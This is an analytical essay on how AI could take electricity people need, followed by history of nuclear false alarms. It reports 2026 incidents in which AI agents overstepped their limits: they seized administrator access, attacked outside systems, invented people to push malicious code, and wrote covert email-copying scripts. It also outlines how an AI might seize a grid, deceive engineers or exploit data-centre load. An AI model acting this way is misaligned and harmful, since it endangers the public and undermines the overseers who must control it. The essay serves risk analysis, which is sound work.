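The agents could control these machines, but OpenAI's account of the intrusions doesn't mention them reserving processors or running extra copies of themselves. They took control of the machines to get through a test. A defender of the electricity scenario could fairly answer that gaining control is the hard part, and that an agent with a use for the processors would have used them. The incident shows that agents can gain this control, but not how often they would have a task that made more computing worth taking.

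### The British tests on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. The challenge used simulated networks, but AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the real internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions that affected or targeted real people and organisations.

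Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their 44 runs. These proportions are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would happen elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind.

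In the most serious sequence of events, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages meant to get people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought that in several cases harm had been close and avoiding it had depended on an alert human.

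AISI concluded that the agent did all this to solve the challenge. A faulty prompt had sometimes led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, so the task's setup is again part of the explanation. But in some runs agents behaved this way even though they had the instructions they needed. They tried to gain other people's trust and access to other people's machines, which can both be means to a goal but are not themselves computing power.

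Willison, a software developer who writes about AI on his blog, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when they had open internet access and no filters. Those conditions explain how the agents could reach real people, but not why they tried to deceive them. A more serious uncertainty is whether the agents knew the people were real, and AISI says its evidence on this is mixed. If an agent thought the internet was part of the simulation, its deceptions are weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real.

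### Incidents disclosed since October 2026

In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported further incidents involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, and had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that its agents were involved in at least 80 cyber incidents. The allegations include misuse of other organisations' resources, but no court has tested them (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had faced the same problem.

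The number of incidents is a poor measure of how often agents seek resources, because the incidents vary so much. Two days after the lawsuit, for example, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts, which it never ran, to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI's tentative explanation, quoted in Hindustan Times, is that the behaviour might stem from training meant to help models resist hidden instructions in the material they read. If so, a safety measure had gone wrong, and the agent wasn't trying to acquire anything.

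### The distance from a power supply

These agents took far less than the electricity scenario requires. The test tokens paid for one job, and the attack on Hugging Face reached dozens of server workers at one company. Even the cluster at OpenAI ran on electricity that people had already arranged and paid for. All the agents worked through software on computers that people maintained, and no report describes one reaching generating equipment or power lines.

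The agents also kept what they took only briefly. Hugging Face's production systems were compromised for about two and a half days. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. At OpenAI, agents regained administrator access on 19 July after staff had removed it earlier in the month. The next day, OpenAI blocked the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model. None of the reports describes an agent that kept running after people decided to shut it down.

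People were much slower to recognise that something needed stopping. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in the research environment. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this period among the company's missed chances. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

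An AI that took a city's electricity could not count on such delays, because everyone in the city would notice at once. Engineers and armies would then resist it, which none of the agents in these cases faced. Secrecy would help such an AI most before the blackout, while it was gaining access to the computers that control the grid or winning the trust of the people who run it. Those preparations would be much more like the incidents of 2026, some of which went unnoticed for months. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

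## How could computing take electricity that people need?

None of the agents in the incidents of 2025 and 2026 left anyone short of electricity. Computing could cause such a shortage in three ways. Companies that run AI might outbid households for electricity. An AI might gain control of a power grid or the people who operate it. Or industry run by AI might grow so large that it takes the land, the materials and eventually the cool climate that people need.

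### How much electricity computing uses

Power is the rate of using energy, and its unit is the watt. A kettle draws about 2 kilowatts (2,000 watts). Energy is power multiplied by time, so running that kettle for half an hour uses one kilowatt-hour. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is the energy that one gigawatt supplies in 1,000 hours, so one gigawatt supplied all year comes to 8.76 TWh. A grid can have plenty of energy over the year and still lack the power to meet demand on a hot afternoon.

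The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity (reprinted by the energy site REGlobal). According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, their use grew by 17% in 2025, to 485 TWh, and will reach about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of world demand, close to the 945 TWh that the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* had projected earlier. These totals cover all data centres, including those that stream films and keep bank records.

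Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026) reports that world electricity demand was 31,779 TWh in 2025, according to the think tank Ember. Generation was about the same, because grids store very little electricity. The last column below shows the average power over each year.

| | Electricity in the year | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2024 | about 415 TWh | 47 GW |
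| Data centres, 2025 | 485 TWh | 55 GW |
| Data centres, 2030 (projected) | about 950 TWh | 108 GW |
| The world, 2025 | 31,779 TWh | 3,628 GW |

Data centres used about 70 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while world demand rose by 849 TWh. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) likewise reports that world generation grew by over 850 TWh, so power companies added more in one year than all the world's data centres used. On a world scale, then, the growth in computing uses a modest part of the new supply and none of the existing supply.

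How much electricity data centres use is uncertain. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new* cites the Energy Institute, a professional body whose estimate of 788 TWh is over 60% higher than the IEA's. Companies disclose too little for outsiders to resolve the difference. On either estimate, data centres use less than 3% of the world's electricity.

World averages also don't show how unevenly data centres are spread. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. By August 2026, large users in Texas had asked the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), for 474 GW, and about 90% of the requests came from data centres. The state's record demand, set that July, was 91 GW, according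 to Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026).

These totals greatly exaggerate what developers will build, partly because some developers apply in several places but build in only one. When ERCOT sorted the Texas requests in September, it conditionally put 204 projects in its top tier and excluded 373 others from its first group study, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The top tier still came to 66.4 GW, nearly three-quarters of the state's record demand. Computing could therefore cause a serious local shortage long before it uses much of the world's electricity.

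### How fast computing would have to grow

Suppose computing used a third of what the world generated in 2025, or 10,593 TWh. (There is nothing special about a third, but few countries could lose that much of their supply without severe rationing.) This is about 22 times what data centres used in 2025. At 17% growth a year, the number of years n follows from:

485 × 1.17ⁿ = 10,593, so n = ln(21.8) / ln(1.17) ≈ 19.6

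If computing's electricity use grew by 17% a year and world generation stayed constant, computing would use a third of the total in 2045. If its use doubled every year, it would reach that share in about 4.4 years, in 2030. Starting from the Energy Institute's higher figure would bring the first date forward by about three years and the second by less than one. World generation is growing too, and if it kept growing by 2.8% a year, computing at 17% growth would not reach a third of the total until about 2049.

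Yearly doubling would quickly run into physical limits. Data centres would need another 485 TWh in the first year and another 7,760 TWh in the fifth, about nine times what the whole world added in 2025. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, which strained the few companies that make them. Transformers, permits and the wait for a grid connection are also constraints. A developer can open a data centre in two or three years, but power stations and transmission lines usually take longer.

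For these reasons, the IEA thinks much faster growth before 2030 has become less likely, though it considers faster growth possible after that. Better efficiency may not keep demand from rising. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but agents and video generators can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text query. An AI with an unlimited use for computing would do more of it as computing became more efficient.

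Growth in computing would leave people short of electricity only if it outpaced growth in supply and people lost the competition for the available electricity. If power companies built 10,000 TWh of new supply for the data centres, people could keep nearly all the electricity they have.

### When computing pays more than people can

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose that competition without any AI seizing power. In its scenario, AI systems become cheaper or better than people at most work, and companies that keep employing people lose out to those that don't, so wages shrink. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of national output and consumer spending about 70%. Households would therefore lose most of their influence over what the economy produces, unless governments redistribute the gains.

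Meanwhile, businesses run by AI buy more of what they need, including land, energy and raw materials, so the prices of these rise even as other goods, such as entertainment, become very cheap. Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish "relative disempowerment", in which people stay comfortable but no longer steer the economy, from "absolute disempowerment", in which people struggle to meet basic needs although the economy around them is rich. Only absolute disempowerment is a version of the electricity scenario.

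Data centres could take electricity from people by outbidding them. Suppose a household uses 10 kilowatt-hours a day at 15 cents each, or about $550 a year. If computing became so profitable that data centres would pay $1.50 per kilowatt-hour, the same electricity would cost the household about $5,500 a year. A rich family would pay that, but a family living on $15,000 a year would have to spend more than a third of its income. It would turn off the heating or the refrigerator, and the data centres would use the electricity it gave up, even though nobody had cut the family off. Waterworks, bakeries and hospitals would face the same price and raise their own prices to cover it.

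People could also lose electricity because nobody maintains the lines that deliver it. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest that an economy devoted to AI might stop maintaining infrastructure that people need to survive. For example, a power company that earned nearly all its money from a few data centres on high-voltage lines would have little commercial reason to repair the wires in a poor neighbourhood.

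This route requires neither a superintelligence nor a misaligned goal, so it is the least technically demanding of the three. It is also slow, so a government could have time to cap electricity prices for households or refuse to connect data centres to the grid. Kulveit's group argues that it might not, since states look after people largely because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would need people much less, and those companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

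So far, governments have been willing to refuse new connections to data centres. On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, told regulators to audit the data centres seeking connections and to let no new ones connect until the audit was finished, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, stopped studying the first group of requests and stopped approving large sites to switch on. New York had gone further with a statewide moratorium, according to Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*.

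The pause also gave regulators leverage to get information from companies. Jacobs reports that only 28 of 377 data-centre companies had answered an earlier survey about their water and power use. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 93% of 465 projects answered ERCOT's questions once their grid connections depended on it. Abbott ordered a separate halt to environmental permits in September, which ended in mid-November. As of 28 November, the National Law Review found no public sign that the pause on grid connections had ended. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators passed new laws.

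This is good evidence that a government can put residents ahead of computing. But Texas politicians still depend on voters who work and pay taxes, so Kulveit and his co-authors would expect them to act this way for now. Their prediction is about a future economy in which politicians no longer depend on such voters. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critical paper, points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps advancing without interruption. Limits on electricity could plausibly interrupt it, because every expansion needs scarce equipment and permission that officials can withhold.

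More computing does not always raise electricity prices. The IEA notes that a new large customer can lower prices where a grid has spare capacity, because it shares the cost of existing power stations and lines. Prices tend to rise where supply is tight or where a power company builds for data centres that never open.

### When an AI controls the grid

An AI might instead take the decision out of people's hands. The steps would be roughly these:

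1. An operator gives an AI authority over part of a grid, or the AI breaks into the operator's computers.
2. The AI gains control of the circuit breakers that connect and disconnect users, and of the instructions to power stations.
3. It keeps the data centres supplied and cuts off other users.
4. It prevents engineers from taking back control, or persuades them not to try.
5. It keeps the power stations fuelled and repaired for as long as it needs them.

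Power companies already use AI to detect failing transformers and to fit more electricity onto existing lines. The IEA thinks this could make supplies more reliable, but it also warns that AI makes cyberattacks easier and more powerful, and that a more digital energy industry has more points of attack. Predicting when a transformer will fail is a much more limited task than deciding which city gets power. The IEA's survey of energy companies found that a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier to using more AI, which suggests that few are close to letting AI control their operations.

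People have already broken into the computers that control power grids. In December 2015, attackers got into those of three Ukrainian power companies and opened breakers, which cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and most customers had power again within hours. Redirecting electricity for months would be much harder than interrupting it, because an AI would have to keep the grid working and stop crews from going to substations to operate the breakers by hand.

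The AI might therefore do better to bribe, threaten or deceive the staff. For instance, an AI in the control room could report that a transformer had failed, so that engineers would accept a blackout in one district as unavoidable while the power went elsewhere. This could work for days, but it seems much less likely to work for months in many countries at once, because engineers can measure the current in a line without relying on the control room.

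An AI with enough money could also set up a data center beside an existing power station and lawfully buy its output directly, leaving less electricity for everyone else. Texas regulates such deals under *S.B. No. 6*, which its legislature passed in 2025. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, has 120 days to study what the grid would lose. The Public Utility Commission then has 60 days to approve the deal, reject it or attach conditions, and the deal counts as approved if the commission misses that deadline.

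### Who loses power first in a shortage

When users draw more power than the stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal level of 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in most other places. If it falls too far, power stations disconnect to avoid damage. This makes the shortage worse, and the whole grid can lose power within minutes. Operators prevent this by cutting off some users, which is called load shedding. They usually rotate the cuts among neighbourhoods and try to spare the lines that serve hospitals.

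Texas rewrote its rules for the largest electricity users because of data centres. Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) reports that ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, expected 130 to 150 GW of additional demand by 2030, compared with a peak demand of 86 GW in 2024. The new law, S.B. 6, mostly concerns sites of 75 MW (0.075 GW) or more.

Once ERCOT has used almost all the reserves it can buy, it can have a large site ordered to run its backup generators or use less power, if those generators can supply at least half the site's needs. For large users that connect after 2025, power companies must also be able to cut off the supply during load shedding, and must install any equipment this requires before the connection goes live. ERCOT must also set up a scheme that pays large users to cut their demand, with at least 24 hours' notice. Critical gas facilities are exempt from the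 forced cuts because cutting them off can deepen the shortage. Texas gets much of its electricity from gas, and gas wells and compressors run on electricity.

The law gives grid operators an option they often lacked, which is to cut off data centres before homes in an emergency. It does not guarantee that every data centre will lose power before any home does, and its requirement for cut-off equipment does not cover many older data centres. But if suppliers build power stations to serve data centres, and operators can cut those data centres off when power is short, homes could end up with a more reliable supply than before.

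That protection depends on who writes the list of critical users and who controls the switches. An AI in control of the breakers could reverse the order in which users are cut off. A change of law could do the same less noticeably. If hospitals, banks and water companies come to rely on AI running in distant data centres, officials trying to protect the public will have a sensible reason to exempt those data centres from cuts. Government policy would then be to cut power to neighbourhoods first.

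### When industry no longer needs people

People and their factories can make only so many turbines, transformers and chips. AI that could run and build factories might remove these limits. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers so well that physical output grows perhaps tenfold. Then robots replace the workers, and robot-run factories build more robots and factories, doubling their number about once a year at first. In the last stage, which is much more speculative, tiny machines copy themselves in days or weeks.

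AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates a similar speed from US input-output tables, the government's record of what each industry buys from every other. These tables can be used to calculate how long an economy would need to produce a second copy of its own machines. The paper estimates that in an economy with no human labour, physical output would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now.

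The agreement between the two calculations is weaker evidence than it seems, because both assume that machines can do all the physical work, which sceptics dispute. An economy needs people to clear blocked pipes and replace cables in awkward places, and if robots do 95% of that work, the missing 5% could still hold up the rest. The calculations are more useful for showing how fast growth could be once robots can do all of it.

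Suppose AI-run industry started with the 55 GW that data centres use now and doubled its supply every year by building solar farms. A solar farm yields very roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. After about eleven and a half years, the solar farms would cover a tenth of the world's land, about as much as all its cropland. Deserts and roofs could take some of the panels, and an AI that cared about people would start there, but one that didn't would use whatever land was cheapest to clear. Well before then, the industry would be competing with people for copper, water and machinery, much as AI companies already compete with other customers for gas turbines.

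Nuclear fission, or fusion if it becomes practical, would need far less land. The limit would then be heat. Almost all the electricity that goes into a computer leaves it as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. If industry releases more heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat as well.

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, or 2,000 terawatts in total, and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. Industry that released 2,000 terawatts of heat would have a similar effect. That is about 550 times the world's current electricity use, so waste heat from today's data centres has no noticeable effect on the global climate. But if computing's electricity use doubled every year from 55 GW, it would reach 2,000 terawatts in about 15 years. Three years later it would release eight times as much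 heat, and no country's agriculture could adapt to that. If it grew by 17% a year instead, it would take about 67 years to reach 2,000 terawatts.

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence that kept building power plants and computers would be limited by how fast the Earth can shed heat, and that people would die of the heat as a side effect. That would be human extinction, whereas taking electricity that people need could be catastrophic without killing everyone.

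The physics is sound, but the limit applies chiefly to nuclear, fossil and space-based power, because solar panels on the ground mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the surface anyway. Whether an AI would behave this way is much less certain. An AI would have its own reason to keep the planet cool, since hot air makes computers harder to cool, but machines can work at temperatures that would kill crops and people. It might also move its computing into space. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires an AI that stays on Earth through about 15 doublings and puts no weight on the people living there. Whether training would produce an AI that indifferent is disputed, as it is in the arguments about instrumental goals.

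### Could people just switch off the data centres?

Data centres are easy to find. If a site uses as much power as a city, it needs high-voltage lines and enormous cooling equipment. The IEA uses satellites to track the construction of AI data centres.

Disconnecting a data centre from the grid does not necessarily switch it off, because it may have backup power. On 10 July 2024, a part failed on a high-voltage line in an area of Virginia crowded with data centres. The line's equipment tried several times to reconnect it, causing six brief drops in voltage in 82 seconds. Data centres with about 1,500 MW of demand then left the grid. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, found in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that the power company had disconnected none of them and that their own controls had moved them to backup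 power.

Many of the data centres had controls that count voltage drops. These typically allow two drops in a minute and switch the data centre to backup power at the third, where it stays until somebody reconnects it to the grid by hand. About 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at the third drop and stayed off the grid for hours. The accident is almost the reverse of the electricity scenario, because it freed power on the grid, but it shows that a data centre can lose its grid supply and keep computing.

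Backup batteries run down quickly, and diesel generators need fuel deliveries. An ordinary data centre cut off from the grid could therefore run out of power in days if people controlled the roads. A site with its own gas-fired power station could keep running for as long as its pipeline stayed open. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, where developers don't want to keep waiting for grid connections. The Texas pause is meant to protect the grid, but sites that generate all their own power may be exempt, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The pause could therefore encourage the kind of data centre that is hardest to shut down from outside.

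Disconnecting many data centres at once also strains the grid. On 22 July 2026, another failed line in Northern Virginia led data centres to cut their demand by 2,970 MW. The sudden loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, recorded a net fall in demand of about 3,800 MW, the largest such event in its history. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes and avoided significant harm. Six days earlier, federal regulators had ordered enforceable reliability standards for data centres, but the rules on how well data centres must tolerate voltage drops are not due until 2027.

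An AI in control of many data centres might exploit this weakness without breaking into a power company. It could threaten to cut their demand by several gigawatts and restore it at the worst moments. The power use of AI servers already swings by more than half its maximum within a second. This is speculation, and PJM coped easily with the loss of nearly 4% of its demand. A deliberate attack would have to be larger or better timed to do serious harm, and operators could respond by permanently disconnecting the data centres.

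The people with access to the switches must also want to use them. When an alert at OpenAI led staff to the misbehaving agents in June 2026, they let the run continue. Operators might also hesitate if an AI shared its data centres with hospital records and bank payments, or ran copies in several countries whose governments distrust one another. A blackout across a whole city would end most of this hesitation. I. J. Good worried about operators who take advice from the machine, but such advice seems unlikely to sway people who have no running water. The off switch is therefore a good defence against a single AI that openly seizes the supply, but it does little against the market route, where the data centres' owners have paid their bills, employ lawyers, and would go bankrupt if the data centres were switched off.

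### Would an AI need the people it deprived?

Computers wear out, and an AI that ruined the society around it would soon lack replacements. Advanced chips depend on specialised factories, chemicals and machines from several continents. According to the IEA, only a few producers, many of them in China, make some of the parts data centres need. Computing also depends on people who deliver fuel and repair power lines, and they need food and water to keep working. A capable AI with long-term plans would understand this, so for now it has a strong self-interested reason not to cause a collapse.

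This dependence would not protect everyone. An AI might supply the engineers and miners it needed and neglect everyone else, as some governments have done. The protected group would have to be very large, because the chip industry relies on many countries and trades. But an AI that cared only about the next few weeks would have no reason to protect even that group. It might use up its spare parts and then fail, too late to save the people whose electricity it had already cut off.

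Robots would weaken the protection much further. The AI would need more than a few thousand of them, and they would have to be able to mine, refine, transport, build and repair, and to make more robots without human help. This is the second stage of Davidson and Hadshar's account. An AI that could wait for it would have reason to stay on good terms with people until then, so the danger would come later and from a much stronger system. People could watch for this stage, because nobody could build an industry of that size in secret.

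### Why take the grid instead of building a new supply?

A superintelligence might have little interest in taking power from the existing grid. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, more than 30,000 times the average power of all the electricity people use. The grid supplies little by comparison, its equipment is ageing, and taking its power would anger millions of customers. Where grid connections are slow, AI companies already prefer to build their own power plants, which is why so many of them have ordered gas turbines. An AI that could design better power stations than people can would have even less reason to fight people for the existing ones.

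Whether an AI would build its own power stations or take electricity from the grid depends on how much time it has. A new power station takes years to build, while the grid already supplies electricity. An AI that expected a rival system to overtake it, or its developers to shut it down next month, could not wait for a new station. It would also need electricity to build its first factories, and would have to take that electricity from the supply people use until the factories produced their own power. An AI that was patient and could defend itself would more plausibly build its own power stations.

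An AI that built its own power supply would spare people only if it stopped growing or left them the resources they need. New power stations use the same copper, turbines and engineers as the old ones, and a grid that can't get replacement transformers will eventually fail even if nobody takes its electricity. For the first few years, building is probably much less dangerous than seizing the grid. But if the AI's supply doubled every year for a few decades, building could become more dangerous, because the AI would by then have taken the farmland or overheated the planet.

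## How close have false alarms come to starting a nuclear war?

Military warning systems have several times reported nuclear attacks that were not under way, with the best-known cases in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995. No leader ordered an attack in response, but people still disagree about how likely such an order was. None of these cases involved AI, though software that sorts warning data could make similar mistakes.

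### How long leaders have

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, so a launch on warning has to happen within that time. The approximate timeline below uses figures for Cold War US systems from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents on false alarms.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
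|---|---|
| 0 | The missiles leave their silos |
| Up to 5 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors |
| About 15 | Ground radars detect the approaching missiles |
| Before 30 | Officers brief the president, who has three to seven minutes to decide, and crews carry out any order |
| About 30 | The first warheads land |

Waiting for the radars gives leaders a second kind of evidence but takes up half the missile's flight time. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast would arrive much sooner. According to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), leaders might then have effectively no time to decide after sensors confirmed the launch.

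US officers evaluated warnings in up to three telephone conferences. Duty officers held a missile display conference to examine a signal. If the signal might be a threat, more senior officers joined a threat assessment conference. The president took part only in the last stage, a missile attack conference. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 78 display conferences about possible threats in 1979, besides 1,544 routine ones. There were only four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and there had never been a missile attack conference.

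Two of those four conferences were held because sensors had detected real objects. In October 1979, a falling piece of an old rocket looked on radar like a submarine's missile that would land off the coast of Oregon. The following March, Soviet submarines fired four missiles in training, and the possible path of one included part of North America. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told the White House that the March conference had ended after five minutes. The other two conferences were held because computers showed attacks that were not happening.

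### November 1979: test data on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian warning centre, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system.

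Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no attack. Defence secretary Harold Brown described these checks to President Jimmy Carter in a memo in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars had detected none. Officers noticed such contradictions within a minute and concluded in under six minutes that the attack was not real. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from when the test data appeared to when NORAD assessed that there was no attack.

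By then ten fighter aircraft had taken off, and so had the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces responded. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. He wrote within two weeks and had access to the military's records, but he also had an interest in reassuring the president.

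Nobody established exactly how the test data got through. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer was to blame (Hartinger, 1980). NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of money. After the alarm, the Air Force set up a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

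### June 1980: the faulty chip

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. The duty controller still sent bomber crews to their planes to start the engines, so that the bombers could escape if the warning was real. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed an attack from submarines.

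Hart and Goldwater traced the fault to a chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The failing chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending.

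Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had decided the warning was false. The sensors showed no launches, and the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference triggered standard precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, the false warnings returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault.

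The date of one famous story about these alarms is uncertain. Former defence secretary Robert Gates wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told him about a 3 a.m. call reporting 250 Soviet missiles, followed by a second call raising the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive placed the story in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, puts it on 3 June 1980. The time of night fits June better, and 2,200 looks like the result of a chip that turned zeros into twos. Gates's explanation, that somebody had loaded an exercise tape, fits November. He or Brzezinski may have combined the two alarms.

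Assessments of the danger also varied. The Soviet news agency Tass said the world had been "on the brink of a nuclear war" for several minutes, according to the New Zealand newspaper The Press (1980). GAO wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had been close to nuclear war. Their judgement is the best supported in this case, because the bombers never took off and nobody asked the president for a decision. But GAO could still be right that the warnings nearly caused a diplomatic crisis. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had written to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger".

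### September 1983: Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from a base in the United States, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty in the bunker south of Moscow that received the satellite data. David Hoffman tells the story in *The Dead Hand*, drawing on interviews with Petrov.

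Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Operators watching the satellite's optical images saw no rocket, but this did not rule out a launch, and the ground radars could not yet have detected missiles so far away. Petrov reported a false alarm because he reasoned that an American first strike would surely involve far more than five missiles, and because he did not fully trust the system, which was new. The radars later found nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the heat of rocket motors.

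Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted the 1983 alarm, had no authority to launch missiles. Had he called the alarm real, his superiors would still have had to believe it, and political leaders would have had to order an attack. Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that neither side would have used nuclear weapons based on data from a single system. Barrett and colleagues likewise treat the alarm as roughly equivalent to an American threat assessment conference that did not escalate. Popular accounts often place the alarm closer to war. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), for example, says that only a doubting officer stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles.

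The false alarm was still dangerous because of its timing. Earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. A later US intelligence review, quoted by The World, concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". If Petrov had confirmed the attack, Soviet leaders would have had to decide whether to wait several more minutes for the radars, knowing that they might lose their missiles if they waited. He deserves credit for sparing them that decision, but nobody knows what they would have decided.

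### January 1995: the Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. The rocket looked to Russian radar operators like a Trident, a US missile launched from submarines. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

Russian planners feared that the United States would begin a nuclear war by exploding a single warhead high above Russia to disable radars and communications. A missile from the seas near Norway could arrive in little more than ten minutes. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said that he had activated the mobile system through which he could order a nuclear attack, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), a reprint of Kimball's article. Within several minutes, operators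 had tracked the rocket long enough to see that it would not land in Russia.

Barrett and colleagues knew of no other case in which such a warning had led an American or Russian leader to explicitly consider an immediate nuclear response. By that measure, the 1995 alarm went further than the other three. But the best-known evidence of Yeltsin's part in it is his own statement the next day. The war in Chechnya was going badly for him, and sceptics suspect that he exaggerated. The Cold War had also ended, so he had much less reason to expect an attack than the Soviet leaders of 1983.

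### Did the safeguards work, or were people lucky?

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied the US alarms in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". The theory applies to systems whose parts affect one another in ways no designer can fully foresee (complexity) and in which one event quickly leads to the next, with little time to step in (tight coupling). Complexity makes some unexpected failures inevitable, and tight coupling lets them spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because the system's design will produce them sooner or later, however rarely.

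The alarm of June 1980 fits this theory well. NORAD constantly sent test messages as a safety measure, and the failed chip turned them into false warnings. A command plane then took off as a precaution, although officers already knew there was no attack. So safety measures can make a system more complex and create new ways for it to fail.

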